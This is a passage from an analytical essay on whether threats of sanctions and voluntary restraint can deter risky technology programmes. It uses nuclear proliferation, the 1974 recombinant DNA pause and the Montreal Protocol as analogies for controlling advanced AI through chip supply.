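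Both of Miller's findings follow from which countries the threat deters. Suppose 10 countries would start a nuclear weapons programme if there were no threat of sanctions. Seven depend heavily on American trade or protection, so they decide not to start. The other three have little to lose, so they start, and sanctions don't stop them. In this example, the threat prevents 70 per cent of the programmes, but the sanctions that are imposed fail in every case.

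The fall in new programmes could have other causes, such as the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty or the end of the Cold War. Miller's stronger evidence is that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. But that dependence often included military protection, so we can't tell from this pattern what a threat to trade alone would have achieved.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that a civilian nuclear industry can make a country easier to deter from seeking nuclear weapons, because it attracts monitoring and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Countries that rely on American chips for their AI industries are in a similar position, so a threat to cut off supplies might deter them from starting a dangerous project. China is more like a country with a weapons programme already under way, since it has leading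 AI companies and is building its own chip industry. A country would also lose more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up nuclear weapons, which earn no income.

### Why famous failures mislead

A country that quietly decides against a weapons programme leaves little for historians to study, whereas failed coercion can lead to a crisis, a war or a nuclear test. A list of well-known cases therefore overrepresents failures, and probably backfires too.

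In the example of 20 countries, suppose sanctions made one of the three defiant countries speed up its programme. A historian who studied only sanctioned countries would find that sanctions backfired in one case out of three. Among all 10 countries that wanted the weapons, the rate would be one in 10.

Of the 20 countries, 17 have no programme. An official might make the opposite mistake and credit the threat for all 17, although 10 of them never intended to start one. To avoid both errors, researchers have to estimate which countries would have started a programme without the threat.

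The timber study is less vulnerable to this problem because the surveyors chose plots at random and recorded the trees that owners left standing. No comparable sample exists for attacks on nuclear sites. Osirak remains prominent partly because there are few other cases. Supporters of a strike on Iran cited it as a success in 2004, while Fields treats it as a warning in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, an article on Israel's 2025 attack.

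### Two cases where restraint held

Biologists paused some of their own research without the threat of legal penalties. In July 1974, a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics. Scientists appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety recommendations.

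Limited coercion came later, in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines and laboratories that broke them could lose its funding. The pause itself relied on scientists' concern for safety and their reputations, and on the fear that politicians would impose stricter rules. It was also short, and came at a time when few laboratories had mastered the technique and hardly anyone was making money from it.

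The pause didn't bind scientists who worked in secret. The Soviet weapons programme was adopting the same techniques in those years. Its leaders had decided to do so before 1974, so the pause can't have provoked that decision. AI researchers have also called for restraint, but their employers have billions of dollars at stake and keep much of their work private.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 relied more on coercion. It required members to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. Poorer members had an extra ten years to comply, and from the early 1990s richer members paid them to switch to other chemicals. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the chemicals fell by about 99 per cent.

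The trade rule made joining something like an assurance game. A country that stayed out lost little while few others had joined, but it lost most of its suppliers and customers once nearly all had. Nobody can say how much of the success was due to the threat of losing trade, because the payments and affordable substitutes also made it easier to comply.

Some people still cheated. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Monitoring stations had detected the violation by sampling the air, so no inspector had to enter a factory. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, countries could check compliance without exposing their secrets.

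AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, and no safer product offers everything that developers hope to gain from superintelligence. No country could have dominated the others by making the most CFCs, either. But a few companies supply the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a group of countries that controlled this supply could put pressure on outsiders. Outsiders could end the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining and accepting the same limits as everyone else, a choice that American chip controls don't offer China.
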